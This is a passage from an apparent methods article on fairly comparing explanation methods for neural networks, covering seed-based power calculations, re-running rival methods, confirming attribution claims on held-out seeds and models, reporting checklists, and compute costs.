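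The sample size is the number of networks. Using a thousand test molecules makes each network's score more precise, but it does not provide a thousand independent comparisons. The team should also name its main comparison in advance, because four methods form six pairs. If all four methods were equally good and the six tests were independent, at least one 95% interval would exclude zero about 26% of the time. The t interval can be misleading when some runs collapse, which is another reason to publish all the scores.

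To plan the number of seeds, let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the paired differences and $\delta$ the smallest difference worth finding. For an 80% chance that the 95% interval will exclude zero (80% power), the team needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With $\sigma = 10$ and $\delta = 5$, the formula gives about 31 networks. With ten networks, the team can reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. The formula uses the normal distribution, which slightly underestimates both figures, so 34 networks and 10 points are safer. The team can estimate $\sigma$ from a small pilot on a different labelled dataset.

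Applying the formula to the graph re-run shows which results ten seeds can support. A handful of networks would have been enough to confirm GSAT's 39-point lead over PGExplainer on Mutag. GNNExplainer's 1-point lead over PGExplainer would take more than 2,000 networks to confirm, if the two methods' scores are uncorrelated. Correlated scores would lower that number, but Miao and colleagues published only averages and standard deviations, so readers can't calculate the paired differences.

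### 8. Show label-based selection separately

The team can repeat the selection using explanation labels on the validation molecules and report the resulting test score in a separate column, marked "requires explanation labels". In the invented search above, the score in that column would be 82 and the main result would be 70. The gap shows researchers looking for a better label-free criterion how much it could improve the score. The label-based score should not affect the main ranking.

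This score is an upper bound only in a loose sense. It covers only the settings that the team tried, and with few labelled molecules, the setting chosen using the labels may have scored best by chance.

### Re-running somebody else's method

When a re-run gives a lower score than the original paper, readers need to know why. The team should first run the original code with the original network design, data and settings, and try to reproduce the published number. It can then change one condition at a time. For PGExplainer on Mutag, this would mean:

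1. reproducing the published 87.3 with the three-layer network and 30 epochs of explainer training
2. training ten new networks of the same design
3. switching to the two-layer network of the re-run
4. training the explainer for 100 epochs

The score after each change would show where the fall to 60.9 came from. The order of the changes can matter, since longer training might lower the score only with the newer network. Making the last two changes in the opposite order would show whether it does.

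Miao and colleagues came close to this approach with another rival, DIR. In their runs, its prediction accuracy was lower than its designers had reported, even after extensive tuning, and the setting in the public code didn't work well. They suspected that the different network design was the cause, so they ran a second comparison using DIR's own design. They scored explanations as DIR's designers had, by the share of the five top-ranked edges that belong to the motif. On Spurious-Motif with $b=0.7$, where DIR had beaten GSAT trained from scratch on explanation AUC, GSAT got 0.50 and DIR 0.25. Poor tuning of DIR can't explain that result, because DIR's designers reported the 0.25 themselves.

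The two methods may also be computing different things. Sarpong and Commey give a short procedure for disagreements between attribution methods, which works equally well for a failed reproduction. The evaluator first checks that both runs explain the same output and score the same kind of feature, then compares their reference inputs and how they represent missing features. The evaluator then reruns each method with many more samples to see how much of the difference is approximation error, and counts only the remaining difference as a real disagreement.

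The DeepLIFT error in the Captum library showed why the team should check for code faults separately. Before publication, the team should send its code and results to the original authors, set a deadline for their reply, and offer to run settings they recommend within the common budget. It should publish the original and re-run scores side by side, whatever the answer.

All of this matters more when the person re-running a method has designed a competing one. Designers know how to tune their own method and notice when it isn't working properly, but they have less reason to keep looking for what went wrong when a rival scores badly. One safeguard is to settle doubtful choices in the rival's favour. Another is to check whether their own method's lead holds against the rival's published score, as GSAT's does on Mutag.

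A re-run is more convincing when its result goes against the interests of the person who led it. Junsuk Choe had designed ADL and helped to design CutMix, but in the localisation re-run he led, neither method clearly improved on plain CAM.

### Finding claims on some seeds and testing them on others

Some researchers want a finding, such as which genes matter, rather than a ranking of methods. They can protect it from lucky seeds by discovering it on one set of models and testing it on another. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-REFINE*, did this with networks that predict people's age from brain scans. Each scan is a table of 3,240 connections between 81 brain regions. The design has four stages:

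1. Train five models with seeds 0 to 4 and compute attributions for 92 validation participants.
2. Keep the 1% of connections with the highest average attribution, provided that at least four models agree on whether a stronger connection raises or lowers the predicted age.
3. Change each connection slightly in both directions. Drop it unless, in at least four models, the prediction moves as claimed for most scans.
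4. Freeze the list and test it on five models with seeds 5 to 9 and on 92 other participants. A claim counts as confirmed in a model if the connection is among the top 5% and the direction is the same.

A connection and direction picked at random would pass the last test about 2.5% of the time. The results were:

| How they found the claims | Claims | Average share confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 33 | 11% |
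| Five models that agree | 32 | 45% |
| Five models, with the perturbation check | 29 | 65% |

Almost nine in ten claims from a single model failed on a new one, so a researcher who trains one network and publishes its top connections should expect most of them not to reappear in another. The value of the perturbation check is less certain. The 45% amounts to 14.4 confirmed claims out of 32 per model. Even if none of the three claims that the check removed were ever confirmed, removing them could raise the share only to 50%. Something besides the check must account for the remaining 15 points of the increase.

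Retraining with new seeds is also a weaker test than retraining on new data. All ten models were trained on the same 429 people, so a pattern peculiar to those people could be confirmed every time. Ridge regression is a linear model whose solution doesn't depend on the seed, so all its claims were confirmed automatically. Boosted trees also reached 100%, but small changes to the claimed connections moved their predictions in the claimed direction only 13% of the time, probably because such changes often leave a tree's output unchanged. A stricter design would train the confirming models on different people.

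Qiao and colleagues' full method retrains the network to agree with published neuroscience, which raised the share of confirmed claims from 40% to 65%. As their own trivial control, they retrained the network towards randomly chosen targets, which raised the share to 54%. More than half of the improvement therefore appeared without the neuroscience, although these figures are imprecise because they come from five seeds.

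### What a reporting checklist should ask

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. Researchers would report the model and the output being explained, the kind of feature, the reference input, how missing features are handled, and the path or sampling method. They would also report which axioms hold, how many samples and which seeds the explainer used, the result of a randomisation check, one score each for faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

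These items let another researcher recompute an attribution, but none covers how the settings, the checkpoint or the trained model were chosen. A team that trained ten networks and published only the one with the best explanations could answer all ten items truthfully. For comparisons of methods, the checklist also needs items on the labels the intended user has, the selection criterion and checkpoint rule for each method, the number of settings and seeds tried, the score for every seed, and the published score of every re-run baseline method. A dated public plan would let readers check that the rules were set before the results were known.

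### What the protocol costs

Post-hoc methods need a moderate amount of computing time because they share networks, so 31 networks are enough for GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and integrated gradients together. A jointly trained model needs more, since every setting and every seed requires a full training run. One search over 30 settings followed by 31 final runs makes 61 runs. IB-subgraph takes 40 hours per run on Spurious-Motif, so 61 runs would take about 100 days on one graphics card. Repeating the search for every seed would take more than four years.

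For prediction models, Bouthillier and colleagues tested a compromise of searching for settings once and then varying everything else. The more sources of variation they included, the closer the results came to those of the full procedure, with about a fiftieth of the compute. This suits the chemist who will copy published settings. A new search adds variation of its own, so if the chemist plans to run one, the team should repeat the search several times for at least the methods that need less compute.

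If the budget is still too small, the team can try fewer settings for every method and publish the curve of expected performance up to that number of settings. Running fewer seeds for only the slowest method, as Miao and colleagues did with IB-subgraph, gives the least certain estimate for the method whose results may vary most.
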